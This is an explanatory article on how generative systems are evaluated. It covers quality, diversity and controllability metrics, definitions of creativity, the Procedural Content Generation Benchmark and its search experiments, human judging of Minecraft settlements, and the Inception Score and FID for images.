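# Automated measurement of quality, diversity and controllability in generative systems, and why creativity is hard to score

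## What is measured: quality, diversity, controllability and creativity

A generative system is a computer program that makes new things, called artefacts, such as game levels, images, sentences or stories. Such programs existed long before today's language models. *The Procedural Content Generation Benchmark* (Khalifa, Gallotta and colleagues, 2025) cites the games *Rogue* (1980), which has an endless supply of dungeon layouts, and *Elite* (1984), which has large systems of stars. People are slow and expensive judges of artefacts, so researchers write automated metrics, which compute a score from a system's output. Most of these metrics concern quality, diversity or controllability. Some aim at creativity, which is much harder to define.

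### No answer key

A spam filter is a classifier that sorts emails into spam and non-spam. To test one, an engineer collects emails the filter has never processed, asks people to label them, and counts the filter's mistakes using the labels as an answer key. A birthday poem has no answer key, because thousands of different poems would suit the occasion and most of them haven't been written.

*A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) starts by contrasting classifiers with generators. A classifier has a well-defined error rate, and with enough test data the measured rate reliably approaches the true one. For generators, it is unclear which number should replace the error rate, and some candidates cannot be measured reliably.

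One approach treats existing human work as a sample from a "true" distribution and measures how closely the generator's distribution matches it. Cross-entropy does this by averaging −log q(x) over real documents x, where q(x) is the probability that the model gives to x. Engineers estimate it from test documents and report it as perplexity. But −log q(x) has no upper limit, so a rare kind of document to which the model gives almost no probability can dominate the true average and still be missing from the test sample. Aiyer and colleagues prove that for this reason no finite amount of test data guarantees a correct ranking of two models.

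Metrics built from bounded tests do better. Each test gives a document a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 for correct code and 0 for incorrect code. The metric is the largest gap, over a chosen family of tests, between the average score on real documents and the average on generated ones. If the family of yes-or-no tests is simple enough (technically, if it has a finite "VC dimension", which limits how many arbitrary patterns the tests can pick out), a large enough sample will rank two models to any desired precision. With a richer family, the best available guarantee is that the chosen model is at most about three times as far from the real distribution as the other model. Evaluators therefore have to decide beforehand which differences matter.

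Manduchi, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *On the Challenges and Opportunities in Generative AI*, observe that developers often care more about the distribution of high-quality outputs than about the distribution of the data, so matching existing work may not be the goal. For example, a model that perfectly imitated all printed birthday verse would produce a lot of bad verse.

### A hundred birthday poems

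Suppose a greeting-card company asks a system for a hundred birthday poems, each eight lines long, for a gardener called Ruth. Quality is how well a poem meets the standard for its kind, which here means that the lines scan, the sentences make sense, and the company could print it. Controllability is how closely the poem matches the request, so a polished twelve-line poem for a sailor would score high on quality and low on controllability. Diversity is how much the hundred poems differ from one another. Khalifa and colleagues, who define the three properties for game content, report each as the percentage of artefacts that pass a test. They add that not every generator needs to be controllable, because a developer can build a new one for each job.

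A program can score quality one poem at a time. It can score controllability the same way if it also has the request, since the same poem may fit one request and miss another. Diversity can only be measured across a set of poems. A system that returns the same excellent poem a hundred times would have a high average quality score but no diversity.

Human judges usually miss this failure too. According to *Neural Language Generation* (2020), a survey of text generation methods, raters typically see only a few samples from a model. They can judge quality from these but not diversity, and they cannot detect a model that merely copies its training text. Manduchi and colleagues make the same criticism of human evaluation, and also object to its cost and the inconsistency of raters.

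Some scores need only the output, while others also need a reference set, which is a collection of existing examples, human-made or real. A program can count lines, search for Ruth's name, or compare the poems with one another without a reference set, but it needs one to measure how closely a poem resembles what poets write or whether it is new. The choice of reference set affects the result, since the same poem might look odd beside Victorian cards and ordinary beside last year's.

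| | No reference set | Reference set |
|---|---|---|
| One poem | Does it have eight lines and name Ruth? | How far is it from the most similar published poem? |
| A hundred poems | How much do they differ from one another? | Do they cover the range of published poems? |

### Embeddings, correlations and machine judges

Before a program can tell how alike two poems are, it has to turn them into numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, by which a neural network represents a text or an image, so that similar items lie close together. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two embeddings a and b point in the same direction:

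cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction is the products of matching entries in the two lists, added together, and the bottom is the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, if each poem is represented by two numbers, poems with (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a similarity of about 0.71.

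*Creativity in AI* (Ismayilzada, Paul et al., 2024), a survey of the field, describes 1 minus cosine similarity as the typical way to compute how different one text is from another. The average distance over all pairs in a set measures diversity, and the distance between one text and a reference set measures novelty. Both measures capture only the differences that the network that embeds the texts was trained to be sensitive to. A string of random words may also be far from every existing poem, so distance alone cannot distinguish invention from nonsense.

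Researchers use rank correlation to check a metric against human judgment. Suppose readers rank five poems 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a metric ranks the same poems 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Spearman's coefficient, ρ, is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a poem's two ranks and n is the number of poems. Four poems are one place out, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A value of 1 means identical order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means reversed order. Kendall's coefficient, τ, is based on pairs of poems. The readers and the metric agree on which poem is better in eight of the ten pairs and disagree in two, so τ is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Because the two coefficients can give different values for the same data, they are not directly comparable.

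*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) uses Spearman's coefficient to relate continuous metrics to human ratings. The coefficient compares ranks, which suits such ratings because a 4 out of 5 is better than a 3, but not by any fixed amount. A high value shows that the metric puts artefacts in a similar order to the raters, but not that its scores are at the right level. When readers disagree with each other, no metric can match them all.

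An LLM judge is a large language model that rates an artefact according to instructions, or picks the better of two. It is easier to run than a panel of readers and can apply whatever criteria the user writes down. Manduchi and colleagues worry that using one generative model to grade another is circular, because the judge may favour outputs that resemble its own. This would amplify its biases and narrow the variety of outputs that developers select. The method also assumes that models evaluate much as people do, which Tutone and colleagues test on short stories.

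### Useful generators and creative outputs

Khalifa and colleagues grant that it may be hard to measure the creativity of a program's output directly. They argue that one can instead measure the usefulness of software that forms part of a creative system by how well its output functions, how diverse the output is, and how well a user can control the generator.

The questions of whether a system is useful and whether its output is creative can have opposite answers. A system that fills the card company's order with a hundred sound, varied poems about Ruth's garden is useful even if every line is a stock phrase. Another system might ignore its instructions and write ninety-nine incoherent poems and one wonderful poem unlike any before it. That poem could be creative, but the company would still be right not to buy the system.

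Diversity is how much the poems in a set differ from each other, while novelty is how much they differ from existing work, so one cannot stand in for the other. A hundred poems copied from different books are diverse, but none is new. If the poems are instead slight variations on a form that nobody has used before, they are new but differ little from each other.

### Definitions of creativity

Most researchers start from the "standard definition" of creativity. Abraham (2023), in *Why the Standard Definition of Creativity Fails to Capture the Creative Act*, quotes its best-known statement, by Runco and Jaeger in 2012: "Creativity requires both originality and effectiveness." Abraham traces the earliest version to the psychologist Morris Stein in 1953. Other writers say "novel" for original, and "useful" or "valuable" for effective. The effectiveness condition is meant to exclude oddities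 that come from ignorance or chance, such as a string of random words.

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher Margaret Boden adds a third condition, that a creative idea or artefact must be surprising as well as new and valuable. An idea can be surprising in three ways. It may be unlikely, such as an unfamiliar combination of familiar things. It may fit a familiar style in a way that nobody had noticed was possible. Or it may seem impossible until someone changes the rules of the style. Boden calls such a style a conceptual space, and holds that people create by combining ideas, exploring a conceptual space, or transforming one.

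Boden also separates two senses of "new". An idea is P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (H for historical) if, so far as anyone knows, no one has had it before. Every H-creative idea is therefore also P-creative. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The remark is not H-creative, because Shakespeare had already made the comparison, but Boden thinks it would be wrong to deny the girl's imagination.

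All these definitions leave open where to look for creativity. In 1961 Rhodes found four themes, now usually called the four Ps, in a collection of 40 definitions of creativity and 16 of imagination (Jordanous, 2016, *Four PPPPerspectives on computational creativity in theory and in practice*). Lamb, Brown and Clarke (2018) explain in *Evaluating Computational Creativity* that the person is the agent who creates, the process is what that agent does, the product is the resulting artefact, and the press is the surrounding culture, which influences the other three and judges them. Jordanous prefers "producer" to "person", so that the term can cover a program.

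A metric that takes only the finished poem as input measures the product and ignores the process and the maker. In some fields this omission matters little. *Creativity versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems*, a position paper, says that a joke is as funny whoever or whatever made it, but that in other fields part of an artefact's value lies in how it came about. Tutone and colleagues note that language models' outputs are arguably as creative as people's if one looks at the product alone, but that philosophers who consider the process and the maker reach the opposite conclusion.

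### What the artefact leaves out

Novelty is a relation between an artefact and whatever existed before it. If a program that has processed a poet's collected works prints an exact copy of a poem the poet wrote in 1890, any score computed from the text alone is the same for both, yet only the poet's version was new when it appeared. Establishing H-creativity would require searching everything that people have ever made, and a reference set is only a sample of that. Establishing P-creativity in a program would require knowing what was in its training data, which outsiders often cannot inspect.

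Whether something is valuable depends on its audience. Boden counts two meanings of "new" and three of "surprising", but in a passage that Abraham quotes, she declines to say how many "valuable" has, adding that "no one could". Abraham also reports the psychologist Robert Weisberg's argument that because judgements of value shift over time, any judgement of creativity that rests on them will be unreliable. Weisberg would drop value from the definition of creativity. Ismayilzada and colleagues give Bach and Van Gogh as artists whose worth the public recognised only long after their deaths. They also point out that in the visual arts people sometimes value novelty itself, in which case novelty and value are no longer separate conditions.

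In the encyclopedia article *Creativity*, Benedek (2026) accepts both conditions, novelty and effectiveness, but says that what meets them depends on time, culture and the evaluator's background. Usefulness also depends on an audience, since someone has to decide what makes a birthday poem good. But a card company can write down its standard before the system produces anything, and a program can then apply it. With creative work, the audience may not know what it values until it has seen the work.

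### Whether to put a number on it

Some researchers conclude that nobody should try to measure creativity. Ismayilzada and colleagues report two such positions: that creativity varies too much between fields to measure effectively, and that it is an inherently human trait that computation cannot model accurately. They list Boden under the second, which is hard to reconcile with *Creativity in a Nutshell*. In that work, Boden leaves aside whether computers can "really" be creative and argues that ideas from artificial intelligence help to describe conceptual spaces and how people explore them. Boden thinks the difficulty is stating aesthetic values clearly enough.

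By the same survey's account, an overwhelming majority of scientists think that computers can model and evaluate creativity. The survey cites for this a 2019 work by Veale and Cardoso, who themselves work in computational creativity, so the size of the majority may partly reflect who joins that field. A recent attempt at a formula is Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*. Adding a score for originality to a score for utility, they argue, would reward an aeroplane made of cinder blocks for its originality and a reinvented wheel for its utility. Multiplying the two removes that fault, but it turns two middling scores of 0.5 into 0.25. They propose a weighted geometric mean:

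C = U^α × O^β, with α + β = 1

Here U is utility and O is originality, both between 0 and 1. If either is zero, so is C, and two scores of 0.5 now give 0.5. The weights are meant to vary with culture and field. A poem with a utility of 0.9 and an originality of 0.4 scores about 0.71 if utility has a weight of 0.7, and about 0.51 if originality has that weight. Calculation alone cannot determine the right weights. Kim and Runco also allow further factors, including intentionality, which they set at zero for anything a machine makes without a human collaborator. With that factor included, any poem a machine writes alone scores zero, whatever its utility and originality.

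Others use expert judgement instead of the formula. In psychologist Teresa Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique, experts rate how creative each work is, and their collective judgement is the score. In *Human-AI Co-Creativity*, Singla, Ravichander and colleagues (2026) suggest that researchers automate this kind of overall rating so that it agrees with the experts while preserving the experts' differences.

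## Game levels: the Procedural Content Generation Benchmark

A program can play a game level to check whether it can be finished, which makes levels easier to score than poems. In 2010, researchers who built level generators still mostly judged them by showing a few sample levels, sometimes with figures for speed or output. Smith and Whitehead, in *Analyzing the Expressive Range of a Level Generator* (2010), objected that a generator that makes tens of thousands of levels in minutes is useless if many are effectively identical. They proposed measuring a generator's "expressive range", the style and variety of levels it can make.

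### Plotting ten thousand levels

Smith and Whitehead tried the method on Launchpad, their level generator for two-dimensional platform games, in which the player runs and jumps. Launchpad generates a rhythm of actions, such as three short hops, and picks a piece of scenery to match each action. They gave every level two scores.

Linearity measures how closely the platforms follow a straight line. A program fits a line to the platforms' midpoints, averages the distances between the midpoints and the line, and rescales the result to between 0 and 1. A score of 0 means a perfectly straight level, and higher scores mean more jagged levels. Leniency measures how forgiving a level is, but higher scores mean less forgiving levels. A gap, an enemy or a fall counts +1, a spring or a crushing block +0.5, a moving platform −0.5, and a jump with no gap beneath it −1. Smith and Whitehead chose these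 weights by intuition. They avoided the word "difficulty" because they thought difficulty was too subjective and too dependent on the order of the obstacles.

Smith and Whitehead then generated 10,000 levels with Launchpad and plotted them as a two-dimensional histogram of linearity and leniency, in which brighter cells contain more levels. The levels clustered towards the straight end of the linearity axis. Smith and Whitehead traced this to a minor change they had made late in development. They had slightly raised the chance that a piece of scenery, once used, would appear again, because early levels lacked recognisable patterns. Upward jumps then tended to follow one another and form long straight slopes. They write that they would never have noticed this without the plot.

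Comparing plots of batches generated with different settings can also show how far a user can steer a generator. When Smith and Whitehead favoured one kind of scenery at a time, leniency shifted drastically and linearity only a little. In the later textbook chapter *Evaluating content generators*, Shaker, Smith and Yannakakis advise choosing scores as far as possible from the generator's own settings. If a generator has a difficulty dial, for example, plotting difficulty can only confirm that the dial works. They also suggest generating larger and larger batches until the plot stops changing.

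Expressive range analysis has no standard of quality, so a plot of broken levels can look as rich as a plot of good ones. It also gives no single number for ranking two generators, and its results depend entirely on the choice of axes. *Landmarks, Monuments, and Beacons* (2025) argues that the usual scores fail to capture what characterises an artefact, and connects this with the "oatmeal problem". A cook can serve thousands of bowls of oatmeal, each with the oats arranged differently, and the diners will still see only oatmeal. The game researcher Kate Compton distinguishes between the feeling that an item differs from the last one and the stronger sense that it has a character of its own. Levels spread across many cells of a histogram may give players neither impression.

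### Twelve problems and three scores

Procedural content generation (PCG) means making game content by algorithm. Khalifa and colleagues, whose definitions of quality, diversity and controllability the previous section used, built the PCG Benchmark so that researchers could compare generators on a common test. They modeled it on OpenAI Gym, a toolkit that gave many different tasks one interface so that researchers could try the same learning program on each. The benchmark has twelve problems, each with its own format and rules. The table gives some of the rules for the standard version of each problem.

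| Problem | What the generator makes | Part of the quality test | What a user can request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcade Rules | Rules for a small arcade game | Players can both win and lose | The layout of the level |
| Binary | A 14 × 14 maze | Longest path of at least 28 tiles | A longer minimum path |
| Building | A tower of toy bricks | Taller than 6 units | The mix of brick types |
| Dangerous Dave | A small platform level | Solvable, with at least 2 jumps | Start, exit, number of diamonds |
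| Elimination | Eight letters for a word game | Contains a short and a long word | Longest run of letters from a real word |
| Isaac | A dungeon of linked rooms | All rooms connected | Number of rooms |
| Lode Runner | A puzzle-platform level | At least 6 gold pieces and 3 enemies | Numbers of ladder and rope tiles |
| MiniDungeons | An 8 × 12 dungeon | Player must kill 12 enemies | Start, exit, number of treasures |
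| Super Mario Bros | A level of 150 vertical slices | A program can finish it; no broken pipes | Enemies, coins, jumps |
| Sokoban | A 5 × 5 crate-pushing puzzle | Solvable, in no fewer than 10 moves | Number of crates |
| Talakat | A pattern of bullets to dodge | Enough bullets, well spread | Bullets at each moment |
| Zelda | A maze with a key, a door and enemies | Connected, with a long enough solution | Distances to the key and the door |

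For every problem, the benchmark runs an "info" function on each artefact to record the facts needed for scoring, such as the solution to a maze. The quality function turns this record into a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is a pass and anything less shows how close the artefact came. The diversity function compares the records of two artefacts and returns 0 if they are identical and 1 if they are different enough. The controllability function compares the record with the user's request. For each property, the benchmark reports the percentage of artefacts in the batch that score 1. It also returns the individual scores, so that a search program can detect when a level has almost passed.

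### Five mazes scored by hand

Khalifa and colleagues illustrate the functions with a maze problem. A maze passes on quality if its solution takes at least 20 steps. Two mazes count as fully different if their solutions differ by at least 5 actions. A maze passes on controllability if its solution has exactly the length the user asked for.

Suppose a user asks for five mazes with 22-step solutions and a generator returns the five below. In this example, the difference between two mazes is the number of steps at which their solutions differ, plus any extra steps in the longer solution. A maze passes on diversity if it differs from every other maze in the batch by at least 5 steps.

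| Maze | Solution | Steps | Differences from the nearest other maze | Quality | Diversity | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right 6, down 2, left 6, down 2, right 6 | 22 | 0 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 2 | As maze 1, but the maze has an extra dead end | 22 | 0 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 3 | Right 6, down 2, left 6, down 2, right 5 | 21 | 1 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 4 | Right 6, down 2, left 6, down 2, right 4 | 20 | 1 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
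| 5 | Down 6, right 2, up 6, right 2, down 6 | 22 | 22 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Batch | | | | 100% | 20% | 60% |

The batch has perfect quality and little diversity. Suppose a second generator returns four straight corridors, each six steps long, running right, down, left and up, and a fifth that goes six steps right and six down. Every pair differs by at least 6 actions, so diversity is 100%, but no solution reaches 20 steps, so quality is 0%. Controllability is also 0%, though it would have been 80% if the user had asked for six steps, with quality still at 0%.

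The percentages don't show how close a maze came to passing. Five mazes with 19-step solutions would score 0% on quality, the same as five empty rooms. The percentages also don't show how many mazes pass on both quality and diversity. If half pass on each, anywhere from none to half could pass on both. The diversity score also depends on the rule about solutions, which counts mazes 1 and 2 as duplicates even though a player who wandered into the dead end would notice the difference.

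### Three ways to search

Khalifa and colleagues tested the benchmark with three simple search-based generators, which make many candidates, score them and keep the best. Each worked on a batch of 100 artefacts for 200 rounds, called generations.

- Random search makes 100 new artefacts at random in every generation and keeps the best 100 out of the old and new ones together.
- The evolution strategy makes 100 altered copies of the current batch, with a 5% chance of changing each element, and again keeps the best 100 of the 200.
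- The genetic algorithm also combines pairs of artefacts. It picks each parent by taking the best of seven candidates, mixes the two parents half and half, and applies the same 5% rate of change. Only the best 10 artefacts pass unaltered into the next generation.

A search maximises a single number, called the fitness. Khalifa and colleagues tried three versions. In these, q is an artefact's quality, t is its controllability and d is how different it is from the rest of the batch, all between 0 and 1.

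Quality only: f = q

Quality, then controllability: f = q/2 while q < 1, and f = (q + t)/2 once q = 1

Quality, then controllability, then diversity: f = q/3 while q < 1; f = (q + t)/3 once q = 1; f = (q + t + d)/3 once q and t are both 1

The steps rank quality first, then controllability, then diversity. If quality rises in proportion to length, a maze with an 18-step solution has q = 0.9, so its fitness under the second formula is 0.45 however well it matches the request. A maze that passes on quality but does not match the request at all gets 0.5, so a maze that fails on quality can never outscore one that passes. Under the third formula, a maze that passes on quality and controllability but has d = 0.2 gets 2.2/3, or about 0.73, and it can improve only by becoming less like its neighbours.

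With twelve problems, three fitness functions and ten repetitions, each generator had 360 runs.

### Usable levels and varied ones

The genetic algorithm ended with at least one usable artefact, meaning one that passed on quality, in 224 of its 360 runs (62%), compared with 191 (53%) for the evolution strategy and 32 (9%) for random search. Most of random search's successes seem to come from one problem, Arcade Rules, where Khalifa and colleagues report that its final batches consisted entirely of usable artefacts. If that held for all 30 runs on that problem, random search succeeded in only two runs across the other eleven problems.

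The genetic algorithm does better on these counts, which show how often a generator found anything usable. The evolution strategy produces more usable artefacts per batch, and in Arcade Rules, Binary and MiniDungeons all 100 artefacts in its batch were usable in every run. Khalifa and colleagues attribute the difference to how many good artefacts each method preserves, 100 for the evolution strategy and 10 for the genetic algorithm. A studio that needs one good level could reasonably choose the genetic algorithm, while one that needs a hundred could choose the evolution strategy.

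No generator produced a usable Super Mario Bros level in any run. The best of the initial random levels scored about 0.13 for quality, and the genetic algorithm more than doubled its starting score but never reached 1. All three generators also failed on Lode Runner, the other problem with large levels. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the size of the levels, the strictness of the rules or the way the generators alter levels may explain these failures, but their data cannot separate these causes.

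Diversity showed the opposite pattern. In Binary, Building, Elimination and Talakat, when the fitness function did not reward diversity, random search kept many artefacts that were unlike the rest of the batch, the genetic algorithm kept fewer, and the evolution strategy kept few or none. This is probably because the evolution strategy fills its batch with slightly altered copies of whatever succeeded first. Random search does not do this, but most of its varied artefacts were unusable. When the fitness function did reward diversity, random search still led on diversity in Building, Elimination and Talakat.

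This makes it hard to accept the paper's conclusion that the evolution strategy gives more usable, more controlled and more unique artefacts "overall", the reason Khalifa and colleagues give for recommending it as a general approach. Their account of the figure supports the claim about usable artefacts but contradicts the claim about unique ones on the four problems where unique artefacts were easiest to find. The evolution strategy may have produced more unique artefacts on some other problems once the fitness function included diversity, but that would not be an overall lead.

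A search could raise its controllability score by discarding artefacts with hard requests and keeping those with easy ones, because each artefact received a random request at the start of a run and kept it. A user who asks for a level with nine crates would not be satisfied with a good level made for someone else's request for two. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest using a fixed set of requests in future experiments.

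Adding objectives sometimes seemed to help. In Elimination, searching for quality alone found no usable artefacts, while some of the searches that also rewarded controllability did find some. But those successes came from very few runs, and "The Procedural Content Generation Benchmark" attributes the difference to chance. With ten runs per setting, small differences between the fitness functions mean little.

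### Searching for quality and diversity together

The third fitness function adds diversity to the other scores, so all the levels still compete for the same 100 places. In quality-diversity search, each level competes only with similar levels. *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity* (Gravina, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) surveys these methods, the best known of which is MAP-Elites.

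To use MAP-Elites on mazes, a designer first chooses properties that should vary, such as solution length and the number of dead ends. Dividing each property into ranges gives a grid of cells, like those in Smith and Whitehead's histogram. The program generates random mazes, scores each for quality and puts it in the cell that matches its properties, keeping only the best maze in each cell. It then repeatedly picks a stored maze, alters it, and stores the result if the matching cell is empty or holds a worse maze. Mazes compete only within their cell, so a high-scoring maze with ten dead ends doesn't replace one with three. The designer ends up with the best maze found for each combination of properties.

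As the program searches, the grid it fills also plots the generator's expressive range. Gravina and colleagues describe a version for Super Mario Bros scenes that handles broken levels by keeping two groups in each cell, one of playable scenes and one of unplayable scenes that the program tries to repair. Its grid recorded whether a player used each of eight game mechanics, such as jumping or killing an enemy, which gives 2⁸ = 256 cells. On average the program filled about 100 cells, or 39% of the grid. The achievable maximum is below 256, because a player cannot kill an enemy in the game without at least jumping, so a coverage score is only meaningful alongside the number of cells that can be filled.

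Bazzaz and Cooper (2025), in *Level Generation with Constrained Expressive Range*, use a constraint solver instead of random changes to reach the empty cells. The solver looks for a level that satisfies a list of conditions, and their program runs it for each cell of the grid in turn. They record the failures as well as the successes, which helps to show where the generator's limits lie. Search of this kind is slow, and Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis (2025), in *Diverse Level Generation via Machine Learning of Quality Diversity*, tried to avoid repeating it by training a neural network on a large set of strategy-game maps made with quality-diversity search. The network's new maps reproduced both the quality and the variety of the originals.

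Some recent generators still add diversity after the levels are made. *PCGRL for Complex Platformers* (2026) describes a generator trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for making good levels. The generator relies on filtering the finished levels, but its developers plan to include quality-diversity goals in training.

### The player behind the score

The benchmark works as well as it does because a computer can run a game's rules. People can agree that the crates in a Sokoban puzzle must reach their targets without agreeing on what makes the puzzle good, and a program can check whether the crates can get there. A program can also easily check whether a level meets a request, because requests specify numbers, positions or layouts.

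Controllability is measured less often in neighbouring fields. Fukaya, Daylamani-Zad and Agius (2024), in *Evaluation Metrics for Intelligent Generation of Graphical Game Assets*, surveyed close to 200 papers on generating images, models and scenery for games and found no metric for it. They could count the settings a tool offers its user, but could not say objectively which were meaningful. The PCG Benchmark avoids this problem by fixing in advance what a user may ask for.

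Running the rules still requires a player, which in most of these problems is a search program. For Super Mario Bros., Khalifa and colleagues use A*, which explores possible sequences of moves and tries first those that seem to leave the shortest distance to the goal. A* can finish levels that a child might not enjoy, because children can get bored or misjudge jumps.

Khalifa and colleagues write that solving one of their problems means only that the levels suit "a specific hypothetical player" for whom the scoring functions were designed, not that they suit any human player. A full score on Super Mario Bros would mean that the levels were playable, had 15 non-floating enemies and used roughly the same mix of tiles as the original game, but not that they were fun.

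Other work suggests that a program's route through a level is more useful for predicting difficulty than fun. Biemer and Cooper (2024), in *Solution Path Heuristics for Predicting Difficulty and Enjoyment Ratings of Roguelike Level Segments*, collected ratings of dungeon levels from 143 players and tried to predict them from features of the levels and their solutions. Features of the solution path helped predict difficulty, but the models predicted enjoyment no better than a simple baseline.

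### Levels that score as different and look the same

In August 2026, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026), in *Procedural Content Metageneration via Program Search and Continual Abstraction Discovery*, used four of the benchmark's problems in a more ambitious way. They had a large language model, GLM 5.2, write the level generators as Python programs, and then improved these programs by evolution. In each of 50 generations, the model rewrote one program or combined two. The system ran the result 30 times and gave it a fitness of

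F = (V + Q + D)/3

where V is the share of levels with a quality of 1, Q is the average quality and D is the average difference between pairs of levels. Since the valid levels count towards both V and Q, this fitness gives quality about twice the weight of diversity. It also leaves out controllability.

Average final fitness was higher in all eight comparisons when the system could collect useful pieces of code from its best programs into a shared library. The comparisons covered four games, each with and without a set of ready-made functions. If the library had no effect, the probability of all eight results going in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.008.

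But when Siper and colleagues looked at sample levels, those made with the library appeared less varied than those made without it, especially in Dangerous Dave. They think the cause is the benchmark's diversity function for that game, which compares only the player's route through the level. Levels with different routes score as diverse even if they look alike. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The evidence is thin because they looked at only a handful of levels per game. Still, the three researchers, two of whom also worked on the benchmark, conclude that its scores do not fully capture visual style, pacing, novelty or the designer's intent, and that people should review the output where those things matter.

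A player's route can be misleading even as a measure of how a puzzle plays. *Representing and Generating Levels Over Time through Playtrace Reconstructive Partitioning* (2026) measures the diversity of box-pushing puzzles in four ways, including a count of unique solutions. Two solutions can send the player along very different paths yet push the boxes in the same directions, so this count can make near-identical puzzles look varied. The paper therefore also reports a count of "unique signatures", a measure from earlier work.

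The benchmark also has no test for copying. In an experiment reported in an appendix, Khalifa and colleagues gave two older language models, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-r1, a description of a game and five example levels, and asked for new levels. Llama 3.2 made more usable levels in Binary and Sokoban, but was also more likely to copy the examples. DeepSeek-r1 seemed to attempt new designs and often produced levels that did not work. The quality score therefore favours copying, and a model that returned each of the five examples once could also get full marks on diversity.

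### Settlements judged by people

The Generative Design in Minecraft competition (GDMC), which began in 2018, uses human judges instead of automated measures. Entrants write a program that must build a settlement on a map they have not seen in Minecraft, a game in which players build with cubic blocks in a large landscape. Judges walk through the results on three maps and give each program a score from 0 to 10 in four categories: how well the settlement fits the landscape, how well it functions, how well it evokes a story, and how it looks. None of these categories can be reduced to a rule that a program can run. A 5 means the settlement looks human-made, and a 10 means it surpasses what an expert could build.

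Hervé and Salge (2021), in *Comparing PCG metrics with Human Evaluation in Minecraft Settlement Generation*, tested whether automatic scores could replace the judges. They ran ten programs from the 2018 to 2020 competitions at the same 20 locations and compared each program's average metric scores with its average score from the judges, using Spearman's rank correlation. Linearity, adapted from Smith and Whitehead, was almost unrelated to the judges' overall score (−0.19 along one axis of the map and 0.15 along the other). Density, another metric from platform games, also correlated only weakly, at −0.24.

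Simple counts did much better. The share of functional blocks, such as beds and chests, correlated at 0.84 with the overall score, and the share of food-related blocks at 0.82. The number of different block types correlated at 0.81 with the storytelling score. The metric that counted decorative blocks correlated at only 0.32 with the judges' score for looks. No metric correlated significantly with the scores for looks or for how well a settlement fitted its landscape, but with ten programs even a correlation of 0.75 was not significant.

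Hervé and Salge checked about 70 correlations and found five with a p-value below 0.01, where chance alone would produce about one. They call this a relatively weak result. The five are also not independent, because the two counts of useful blocks are related and the function score is part of the overall score. It's also unclear how well the counts that correlated with the judges' scores would still track them if programs were optimized for those counts. A program could raise its share of functional blocks by filling a field with beds, presumably without raising its scores from the judges.

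*An Examination of the Hidden Judging Criteria* analyses the comments that judges left from 2018 to 2020 and finds that they valued usable settlements with a coherent theme and some connection to the real world. A program can partly check usability by testing whether paths connect and doors open, but the theme and the connection to the real world depend on what a visitor recognises.

Only eight GDMC judges returned full scores in 2018, eleven in 2019 and eight in 2020. The maps also changed from year to year, so scores from different years are not strictly comparable. GDMC uses ratings, but Shaker and colleagues recommend asking people to rank game content instead, because ratings are less consistent and produce lower agreement between raters.

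The GDMC competition still uses human judges. *AI Settlement Generation Competition in Minecraft*, its call for the 2025 round, describes a panel of experts and members of the public, and the IEEE Conference on Games' *Competitions at IEEE CoG 2026* again specifies human judges for the 2026 round. The 2025 call lists 11, 12, 21, 11, 7, 4 and 5 entries in the seven earlier years, so researchers who want to calibrate a metric against the judges still have few programs to work with.

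## Realistic images: the Fréchet Inception Distance

A program can check whether a maze has a way out, but no comparable rule exists for checking a photograph of a dog. Researchers who build image generators therefore compare generated images with real ones. Since 2017 most of them have reduced the comparison to one number, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better. Much of this work uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, such as breeds of dog and kinds of vehicle. The generator receives a class and must produce an image that belongs to it.

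*The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) describes FID as the closest thing image generation has to an arbiter. According to the paper, a half-point change reorders the leaderboard, and budgets of more than a million hours of computing time depend on which design scores a few decimals lower.

### From the Inception Score to FID

An earlier metric, the Inception Score, uses Inception-v3, a neural network trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's classes. For each generated image the network outputs a probability for every class. As *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026) summarises it, the score rewards confident classifications of single images and a variety of classes across the set:

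IS = exp(average over images x of KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y)))

Here p(y|x) is the list of class probabilities for one image, p(y) is the average of those lists over all the generated images, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two lists differ. The highest possible score equals the number of classes. A generator could come close to it by repeating one easily recognised picture of each class.

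The formula also uses no real images, so a high score doesn't show that the generated images are realistic. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured an Inception Score of 232 for 50,000 real ImageNet photographs and scores above 300 for several generators.

FID adds the missing comparison. Martin Heusel and colleagues introduced it in 2017, and *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) traces the mathematics to a 1957 paper by Maurice Fréchet on distances between probability distributions. The calculation has three steps.

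1. Pass the real images and the generated images, usually 50,000 of them, through Inception-v3. For each image, keep the 2,048 numbers that the network computes just before it chooses a class. These numbers are the image's embedding.
2. For each set, compute the mean of every number (μ) and the covariance matrix (Σ), which records how much each number varies and how it varies together with the others. This amounts to fitting a Gaussian, or bell curve, in 2,048 dimensions.
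3. Compute the distance between the two Gaussians.

FID = |μr − μg|² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½)

The letters r and g stand for real and generated, and Tr sums a matrix's diagonal entries. The result is the smallest average squared distance that the points of one Gaussian would have to move to turn it into the other. It is zero when the means and covariances match.

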